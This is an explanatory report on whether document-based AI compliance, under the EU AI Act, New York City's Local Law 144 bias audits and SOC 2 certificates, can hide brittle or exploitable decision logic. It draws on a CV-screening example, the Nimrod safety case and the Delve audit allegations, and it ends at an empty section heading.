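# Whether documentation-based AI compliance can hide brittle or exploitable decision logic

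## What AI compliance documents contain and who checks them

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly have to show that those systems meet a law or a standard. They mostly do this with written records, such as technical files, certificates, audit reports and published accounts of their own tests. Compliance is documentation-based when it is shown mainly through such records rather than through new tests that a reviewer runs on the system. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, relies heavily on this approach for "high-risk" systems, roughly those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A reviewer can find every record in order even when nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions, or when the system fails after small changes in its surroundings or is easy to trick.

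In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through an example of such a review with developers and compliance staff at a bank. The example is a generic CV-screening tool built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) supplied by another company. The tool extracts the text of each CV and the job description and turns them into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It scores each applicant by how close the CV's vector is to the job description's, then ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final choice.

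The reviewer of this tool receives a file containing a statement of the tool's purpose, an outline of its design, an account of the data, signed test reports, a risk assessment and a plan for monitoring the tool in use. The reviewer checks whether the file holds adequate evidence for each of Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight and technical performance. Punzi and colleagues turned these articles into a checklist of questions for this review. The legal procedure does not require the reviewer to run any CVs through the tool. The developers should have done that earlier, and the reviewer reads their report. For recruitment software, the reviewer may be a colleague of the developers, since the Act lets the provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name) carry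 out the assessment itself.

Some of the file is hard for the bank to complete. The bank is legally responsible for the finished tool, but it knows only what the supplier discloses about the underlying model. Punzi and colleagues point out that even when a model is openly released, people can inspect its parameters, the numbers set during training, and still not understand how it works.

### Opaque, brittle, exploitable

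Decision logic is whatever inside a system turns inputs into outputs, whether written rules or learned parameters. It is opaque when people cannot follow it well enough to predict or explain the outputs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives opacity as a reason for the law, because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system treated a job applicant unfairly.

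Brittle decision logic works under the conditions it was tested in but fails when ordinary use changes those conditions. Decision logic is exploitable if someone can deliberately find inputs that make it fail. These are separate properties, as CV screening again illustrates, and a clear explanation of the system would not necessarily fix them all.

Older screening tools score a CV by weighted keyword overlap with the job description. Punzi and colleagues call these methods comparatively transparent but weak at capturing meaning. Anyone with the list of weights can recompute a score by hand, but they can also push a CV to the top of the ranking by pasting the right words into it in white type on a white background. A published rule can therefore be highly exploitable, and publishing it makes cheating easier. The rule is also brittle, because an applicant who ran a department for ten years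 loses points if their CV never uses the word "management".

An opaque model can still be robust, and in narrow cases engineers can prove it. In randomised smoothing, they add random noise to many copies of an image, let a classifier label each copy and take the most common label. They use that label's frequency to calculate a distance within which no change to the pixels can alter the answer, with a small stated chance of error. The calculation doesn't require knowledge of the classifier's internals. The guarantee covers only small changes in pixel values (a new camera angle is a much larger change), and the stable answer may still be wrong.

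Brittleness and exploitability can also occur separately. A model that misreads X-rays whenever a hospital replaces its scanner is brittle, but a patient could not exploit that weakness without control over the scanner. A spam filter may handle ordinary mail well for years and still be exploitable by a sender who keeps trying variants until a message gets through. A file meant to show that a system is safe therefore needs separate evidence on each property.

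### The documents

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose, versions, hardware and user interface. It must also explain how the system was developed, including any third-party components, and where the training data came from and how it was labelled. The documentation must cover human oversight, known performance limits, the risk-management system and the plan for monitoring after release. The provider must also describe the tests and their metrics, and include logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. These test records must cover robustness, which the Act requires at an "appropriate" level.

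Annex IV also requires a description of the system's "general logic", its main design choices and what it is designed to optimise. For a keyword screener, this is close to a full account of its decision logic. For the language-model screener, the provider can truthfully write that a pretrained model converts text to vectors and that the tool ranks applicants by similarity, but a reader would still not know why one applicant ranked above another.

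Good documentation is still useful. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) designed templates for meeting the Act's requirements, with separate forms for datasets, models and applications. They tried them on a dataset of skin tones, a neural network that picks out human silhouettes in photographs and a system that monitors safety on a construction site. They treat each version of a document as a record that nobody may edit afterwards. If the construction-site system misses a hazard, an investigator can then establish which model was running, what data had gone into it and what its developers knew about its limits, none of which could be recovered by testing after the accident. Small companies may file simplified documentation, an option that the EU's 2026 amendments extend to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation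 Timeline*.

A management-system certificate applies to an organisation rather than to a particular AI system. The usual one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An organisation that wants the certificate sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, selects controls from the standard's annex or justifies leaving them out, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. An outside certification body then examines the documents, checks what the organisation does in practice, and normally returns every year of a three-year term. Its auditors check whether the organisation has a process for testing models and follows it, but they do not certify that any particular model passed a demanding test. The organisation itself proposes which of its activities the certificate will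 cover.

Published bias audits are much narrower and report actual numbers. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-known source of them. An employer there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

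If a tool selects 40 of 200 women (20%) and 60 of 240 men (25%), the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum. The ratio can reveal a large disparity that the employer never noticed, but not how the tool chooses within each group. Given enough applicants, a tool that selected them by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.0 for every group.

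A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It developed from the model card, a short template from 2019 which, according to Lucaj and colleagues, covers a model's intended use, performance and limitations. System cards for the most capable general models can exceed a hundred pages and often describe failures in detail, but the developer largely decides which tests to run and how much to publish.

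Those developers also write safety frameworks, which state the risks they measure and what they will do at each level of risk. Some US states have begun to regulate these companies' safety documents and audits. In the EU, a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models commits developers who sign its safety chapter to a "Safety and Security Framework". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part of the Code on who answers for risk inside the company. The framework must describe how the developer divides four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code also requires that the people who hold these responsibilities have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. An outsider can check such commitments against an organisation chart and a budget, but needs other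 evidence to judge whether the model behaves well.

### Four kinds of check

How far any of these documents can be trusted depends on who checked it and what they examined. In a self-declaration, the developer checks its own records against the requirements and signs a statement that they match. A system card is a self-declaration in this sense, and so is the EU declaration of conformity that the CV-screening provider signs. The people who do this know the system better than any outsider, but they work for the company that wants to release it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

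To certify a management system, an outside auditor examines the organisation's routines. In an outside review of records, the reviewer instead reads the file on one particular AI system, questions the provider, and looks for gaps and contradictions. A careful reviewer can catch many problems this way, such as test data that do not match the system's stated purpose or a risk that the provider named but never addressed. But the reviewer depends on tests that the developer designed and ran.

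In outside testing, somebody independent of the developer runs the system on inputs they choose themselves. It is the only one of the four checks that produces new observations of the system's behaviour. However, testers sample only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and without a file they may not know what the system is for or which conditions its developers did not test.

Real procedures mix these kinds of checks. For example, a New York bias auditor often calculates impact ratios independently, but uses records of past decisions supplied by the employer. A report can be called "independent" because the checker is independent of the company, even if the checker never examined the system directly.

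### Which systems need an outside body

Under the AI Act, conformity assessment is the process by which a provider, or an outside body, establishes that a product meets the legal requirements. The outside body is usually a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. Article 43 determines whether the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment. The process depends heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

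| High-risk system | Who assesses it before release | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses in Annex III, points 2–8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute "common specifications" | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
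| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body, or a public authority for some police and migration uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the law for that product prescribes | 2 August 2028 |

Annex VI sets out internal control in three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements. It then verifies that the design process and the monitoring plan are consistent with the documentation. Other articles require the provider to test the system during development, but the assessment itself compares records with the rules and with practice.

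A notified body working under Annex VII starts from the same material. It assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where needed. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after making a reasoned request and once other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. How often the review of records leads to testing by the notified body will depend on that body's habits and staffing.

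Article 43 prescribes internal control, with no notified body involved, for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment and education. It lets providers of biometric systems choose between internal control and a notified body once the standards are in place. Verma and colleagues overstate the role of notified bodies when they describe them as responsible for evaluating high-risk systems generally and write that biometric systems require one. The lawmakers explain in the Act's recitals that certifiers have so far gained their experience in product safety, so it is appropriate to limit outside assessment in an initial phase. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses. Authorities can also demand the file after release and, if it does not settle whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, arrange for tests.

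Providers have some influence over whether a system counts as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a commentary on the Commission's draft of May 2026, notes that the main test for Annex III is the intended purpose as the provider states it. The draft is stricter for products. Even if a product's own safety law lets the manufacturer assess a toy or a machine internally, the AI inside it can still be classed as high-risk.

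### Dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline page last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates do not depend on when the standards arrive. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Nobody can yet study how well compulsory Annex IV files work, because no provider has had to produce one.

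The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks as reasons for the changes. The Commission had asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts.

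By 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act was in effect. This standard, EN 18286, specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Compliance with it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption.

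The only part of the Act with a finished European standard is the part about how a company organises itself. European Parliament Research lists the rest as still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard for Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself. The bank in the opening case could follow EN 18286 fully and still gain no presumption that its tool ranks applicants accurately or withstands manipulation. If the missing standards or common specifications don't arrive in time, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body from December 2027, and the unqualified statement by Verma and colleagues will be right in practice.

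Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026 and points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code brings no presumption of conformity. The drafting of EU AI standards has also drawn a complaint about openness. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised with the Commission how the organisations responsible for the standards develop them.

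## What has to be true for a passed review to show that a system is safe

Suppose the missing European standards are published, the bank completes its file on the CV-screening tool, and the reviewer finds adequate evidence under every article. The bank can conclude from this passed review that the tool is safe to use on applicants only if six other premises are also true.

1. The records are true. Somebody ran the tests in the file, got the results reported there, and ran them on this system. A signature shows who is answerable for the report, but a false report can carry one too.
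2. The records describe the version in use. Developers retrain models, suppliers update them, and employers change settings such as the score an applicant needs. A test from March supports a claim about the tool in October only if nothing important has changed in between.
3. The measured properties are the ones safety depends on. A tester can measure one property accurately while the harm comes from another. A certifier could approve emotion-recognition software for its handling of data, for instance, without asking whether faces reveal emotions.
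4. The tests cover hostile as well as ordinary use. Good results on honest CVs are evidence about honest applicants. Once applicants learn to hide keywords in a CV, the tool receives inputs that its testers never sampled.
5. The stated reasons are the real ones. If the provider says that the tool ranks people by relevant experience, the recruiter uses that explanation to guess how it will treat an unusual CV. The guess will be wrong if the tool actually responds to something that merely tended to accompany experience in the test data.
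6. A reviewer would have noticed if any of these had failed. That takes time, skill, access and a willingness to refuse approval. It also assumes no audit manipulation, in which a company changes what the auditor sees so that it differs from what users get.

A system can be safe even if one of these premises is false. A tool with an invented test report might work well, but the report would not be a reason to think so. Modest doubts about each premise add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would be true only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The real chance would usually be higher, because a careful company will tend to satisfy several premises at once.

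### A hiring tool that picks at random

A vendor sells a CV screener that never reads the CVs. It gives each applicant a random number between 0 and 1 and shortlists everyone whose number is below 0.25. An employer uses it on 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and it shortlists 512 men and 489 women.

men: 512 ÷ 2,000 = 25.6%

women: 489 ÷ 2,000 = 24.5%

impact ratio for women: 24.5 ÷ 25.6 = 0.96

This is an excellent result for a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144. US federal agencies use a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. With groups this large, the lottery would fall below 0.8 only about once in 20,000 runs. For tools that give scores, the law instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Random scores would put about half of each group above the median, so that ratio would also be close to 1.0.

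The tool still has no valid logic. If 400 of the 4,000 applicants would do the job well, its shortlist of about 1,000 will contain about 100 of them. That is the same 10% as in the whole pool, so the tool does no better than picking applicants at random.

Every record in this audit can be true and up to date, and the auditor has made no mistake. The ratio measures whether the tool selects women less often than men, and the tool doesn't. Only the premise about measured properties fails, and only when someone takes 0.96 as evidence that the tool finds good candidates. An easy extra test would expose the lottery. If the auditor ran the same 4,000 CVs again, only about 250 of the 1,000 people on the first shortlist would appear on the second. A dishonest vendor could pass that test by calculating the "random" number from the text of the CV, so that identical CVs always got identical results.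 The auditor could then expose the lottery by adding a comma to each CV, which would redraw the number. Local Law 144 doesn't require either test.

Small groups cause the opposite error. With 20 men and 20 women, the same lottery produces a ratio below 0.8 about two times in three, so a low ratio in a small group is weak evidence of bias. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but how many people that is depends on the size of the pool.

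Random numbers have been used in real audits as data rather than as the tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found an audit whose applicant scores came from a Python random-number function, so the resulting ratios reflected that function and had no clear connection with real applicants. The law allows such "test data" when there are too few records of real use for a statistically significant audit.

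### Local Law 144 in practice

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The employer must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation per day.

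Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guidance that employers need not act on the results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied, but it may still be liable under the New York State Human Rights Law, which since a December 2025 amendment has expressly covered practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. An employer sued over such an effect may have to show that its tool is job-related and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the business need. The lottery's owner would probably never have to show this, because the lottery creates no disparity to sue over.

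Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools fall under it. The audits did reveal disparities, with 53% containing at least one ratio below 0.8, always in the figures by race or by race and sex combined. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) prefer to call these documents "disparate impact audits" because they measure one kind of bias and only for race and gender.

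Many of the published ratios are also less certain than they look. Some 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. If x applicants have missing data, that group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

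Suppose a tool selected 50 of 200 women and 25% of men, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1.0. If all 100 were women, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 17% (50 ÷ 300), if none of them were selected, to 50% (150 ÷ 300), if all were. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.67 to 2.0. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the missing numbers could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

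The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then post an audit containing little or none of its own data, even though employers set different cut-off scores. Even an employer's own data can mislead, because for scoring tools the law has auditors compare how often each group scores above the median. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and exactly 500 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 100 scorers, 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of interview rates is 3% ÷ 7%, or 0.43.

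City officials missed many potential problems when they reviewed the audits. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had checked 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same 32. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about these tools never reached the department.

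Those figures bear directly on the premise that a reviewer would have noticed a problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same published audits, so better reading could have caught the issues without new software tests. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement from the department overall, but it is not yet clear how much of that effort will go into hiring tools.

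### Controls and tests under the AI Act

Local Law 144 at least requires somebody to calculate a number from a tool's outputs. The EU's AI Act imposes a much wider range of duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) groups the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 smaller ones and matches them with 66 activities an assessor could use to verify them. It labels each activity as either a control, which checks governance, documentation or procedure, or a test, which evaluates the system empirically. Counting the labels gives 53 controls and 13 tests.

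| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
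| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

The count exaggerates the role of documents in some respects. Some controls can be checked directly. For example, one is to confirm that a human operator can take over the system at any time, which an assessor might do by pressing the override button. The 66 activities also vary in effort, since a serious attempt to break a system can take longer than a dozen policy checks. It also makes sense that quality management and record-keeping have no tests, because those duties concern what an organisation does.

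In other respects, the count overstates how much testing the assessor does. In several of the 13 tests, the assessor finds out whether somebody else has tested the system. For robustness to attack, the assessor is to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted". For technical documentation, the only test is whether the performance and robustness evidence is compiled and traceable. An assessor could do both by reading reports. The two explainability tests check whether the system provides explanations, through recognised techniques or visual highlighting, and neither requires the assessor to check that the explanation matches what produced the output.

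Human oversight is the most surprising row, because an assessor could easily test it by planting errors in the CV tool's rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch. The mapping instead contains only seven controls for this row, such as checking that operators can supervise the system and that it keeps logs. An organisation could pass all seven even if its recruiters approved every ranking they saw.

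Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reusable starting point and don't claim that it is exhaustive. They tried it on software that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. In this case the developers did run tests, putting early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacking the system with synthetic messages. How much testing an assessment under the mapping involves will depend on who carries it out.

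### Warnings from accounting and aviation

The worry that reviewers check paperwork instead of the work itself is much older than AI regulation. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, developed it in *The Audit Society* (1997). By then, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Power argued that auditors in these fields often examined an organisation's internal controls instead of the quality of its work, because controls leave records that an outsider can check at reasonable cost. This gave organisations a reason to produce more of those records. In an earlier article he described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase that Verma and colleagues quote in their account of AI audits.

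Power saw two ways auditing could go wrong. An organisation might keep its audit work separate from its real work, so that only the files improve. Or the audit might come to dominate the real work, so that staff pursue whatever the auditors measure. An AI company could do the first by leaving its compliance file to a department that the engineers never talk to, and the second by tuning a hiring tool until its impact ratio looks good. Power's argument was mostly conceptual and he didn't measure how often either failure happens, but it is a good reason to look for both in AI compliance.

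In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

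*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as a paper exercise. They had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they missed the danger that leaking or overflowing fuel could reach a very hot pipe. The outside adviser and the customer accepted the work anyway. Of the six premises, the one about the reviewer failed most clearly here, even though the reviewer was supposed to be independent.

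Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. He recommended shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. His findings therefore support the use of careful safety cases, but they apply only partly to AI. An engineer with drawings and a torch could have traced the path from the fuel to the hot pipe, but nobody can trace a similar path through the billions of learned parameters in a typical large language model. Even people who prepare an AI safety case very carefully may have to rely on tests where the Nimrod team could have relied on inspection.

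### What documents are for

Defenders of documentation can reply that much of this criticism attacks a claim they never made. In their view, documents are meant to establish who did what, make somebody answerable for it and discipline the company's own work, while proof of safety has to come from elsewhere. Buscemi and colleagues similarly use controls to establish accountability and traceability and tests to provide empirical evidence, and they rank neither above the other. Verma and colleagues make a related point about opaque models, arguing that good records and logs let outsiders examine and correct a system even when nobody can fully explain it.

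There is some evidence that examining process finds real problems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to the people affected by a system, then grade both how the organisation built it and how well it works. The researchers tried the review on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and found problems specific to each system. This is an early result from two pilots that the researchers ran themselves. They say they have not tried to establish whether a better process causes better outcomes, which they treat as a widely accepted premise. They examine process and outcomes together because each gives an incomplete picture.

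The defence is right about what documents can do, and its more modest claims depend on fewer assumptions. Investigators tracing a failure after an accident need accurate records that match the version in use. They don't need the original tests to have covered hostile users, and a record showing that nobody tried such tests may be what they are looking for. Liability works similarly. Employers that publish a low impact ratio and keep using the tool give future claimants useful evidence. That risk may persuade employers to fix the tool first, but it may also lead them to keep bad news private. DLA Piper advises companies to consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits with outside lawyers, which they could generally keep confidential in a lawsuit.

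But traceability and liability mostly help after something has gone wrong, and the law also uses these documents to decide what may go on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool may release it after passing its own review of the records. If the records aren't meant to show that the tool is safe, evidence of its safety has to come from the tests behind them, which the provider chose and ran. The defence doesn't address whether those tests were any good.

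People outside the process also take the documentation to prove more than its defenders say it does. Gerchick and colleagues recount that when Local Law 144 took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not include the number of applicants in each group.

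## Records that are false, generic or out of date

In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a US company that sells compliance software, of helping hundreds of businesses get security and privacy certificates with invented records. If the accusation is right, the first assumption behind a passed review, that the records are true, was wrong for all of those businesses.

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Most of the dispute concerns SOC 2 reports, which large US companies often request from software suppliers before they buy. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountancy firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, such as who can open customer data and how staff respond to a break-in. The company describes its systems and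 lists its controls, but the auditor must design the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. A "Type II" report covers how well the controls worked over a period, usually three months for Delve's customers.

### The accusation and the reply

In December 2025 somebody emailed Delve's customers about a publicly accessible spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports. In *Delve* (2026), an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver analysed 494 draft SOC 2 reports from the spreadsheet and says that people at other client companies helped. One stock sentence about software that scans employees' devices appeared in 493 of the drafts. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* turned this into a claim that 493 of the 494 reports were "near-identical", but a shared sentence shows only that the drafts came from a common template.

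The 259 Type II drafts are stronger evidence. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in every one. According to all 259, the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. Even if each company independently had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7% (0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.07). With a 90% chance for each company, the chance would be about one in 700 billion. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict while the space for the company's description of its business was still blank. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) lists a related allegation, that drafts marked controls as effective without evidence.

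According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, independent licensed auditors, not Delve, test the controls and issue the final reports. The company attributes the repeated wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that auditors provide. It also says the ready-made board minutes and policies on its platform are starting points for customers to edit, not fake evidence.

Templates explain part of the evidence well. Two honest auditors can test the same control in the same way, and 494 reports can reasonably share one description of a password policy. But templates don't explain identical findings about things that differ between companies, such as whether a customer left. Those findings could be innocent if they were placeholders, which would fit Delve's account that customers receive a draft before the auditors test the controls. The dispute therefore depends on what the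 auditors did after that. DeepDelver compared one customer's draft with its final report, found no change except the auditor's digital signature, and says that the other companies' reports follow the same pattern. The auditors' working papers would show when they ran their tests and what they examined, but Delve's replies don't include any.

DeepDelver is anonymous and openly hostile to Delve, and some of the claims about what individual employees knew are guesswork. Other parts of the account are easier to believe because they embarrass DeepDelver. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. It then stayed silent when Delve's software used those policies to give clients false answers about the company's security. Many clients never opened the SOC 2 report. Stricter ones asked for proof, and the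 company had none for a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired testers) that it had claimed but never run. It lost several deals while those checks dragged on. So buyers can sometimes expose a false record by asking for the evidence behind it.

Buyers would have had more trouble spotting the repetition. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises them to be suspicious of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations, but a buyer normally sees only one supplier's report, in which three months without incidents looks ordinary. Noticing the pattern requires comparing many reports, which in this case happened only because of a leak.

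### What has been established since

In April, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered them free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen internal data for a smear campaign. If true, that would explain how the spreadsheet leaked, but it wouldn't make the contents false, and Kaushik's post confirms that the spreadsheet was Delve's. In another statement, Delve again denied faking evidence or signing audit reports.

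Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x as Delve clients that announced moves to rival platforms, although Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Sebastian Hills reports on the news site Villpress that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust. Y Combinator could have lost trust in the company without knowing whether the reports of Delve's customers were false.

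No court or regulator was known to have ruled on the allegations by October 2026. WeMoral reports that a class action followed, but a lawsuit would not show that the claims are true. The public record supports the conclusions that hundreds of drafts existed, that many contained audit findings that cannot all have come from real tests, and that Delve has conceded unspecified shortcomings. Whether auditors signed those findings without checking them is still in dispute, so the record does not establish that Delve sold fake audits.

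### LiteLLM and the scope of a security certificate

LiteLLM, a Delve customer, makes software that lets developers use many companies' language models through a single interface. It held certificates obtained through Delve when it had a malware incident. According to Simplify's company profile, *Delve Technologies*, LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would get new certificates through Vanta, a Delve competitor, and use its own auditor.

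No known evidence links the certificates to the malware. To show a link, an investigator would have to find that LiteLLM lacked a control its auditor had certified, and that this control would have stopped the attack. Companies with honest audits also get hacked, because auditors check samples of evidence from a past period and no set of controls stops every attack.

Even a genuine SOC 2 report contains very little about an AI model. It evaluates an organisation's internal controls over areas such as security, availability and privacy, as Mondaq explains. Many of Delve's customers also wanted a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. If the supplier of the model in the bank's CV-screening tool held both, the bank might learn who is allowed to replace the model and whether the supplier logs each replacement. But it wouldn't learn from them,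 or from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whether the tool ranks applicants well or how easily applicants can trick it.

The Delve affair is evidence about how compliance records get made. Nobody has alleged that it involved forged test results for an AI model, but the same shortcuts would be possible with the technical files that the EU's AI Act requires. A software vendor could supply a file with most of the answers filled in, and a busy provider could sign it. Often, no outside auditor would check the file before the AI system was released.

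### Convincing files for systems that do not exist

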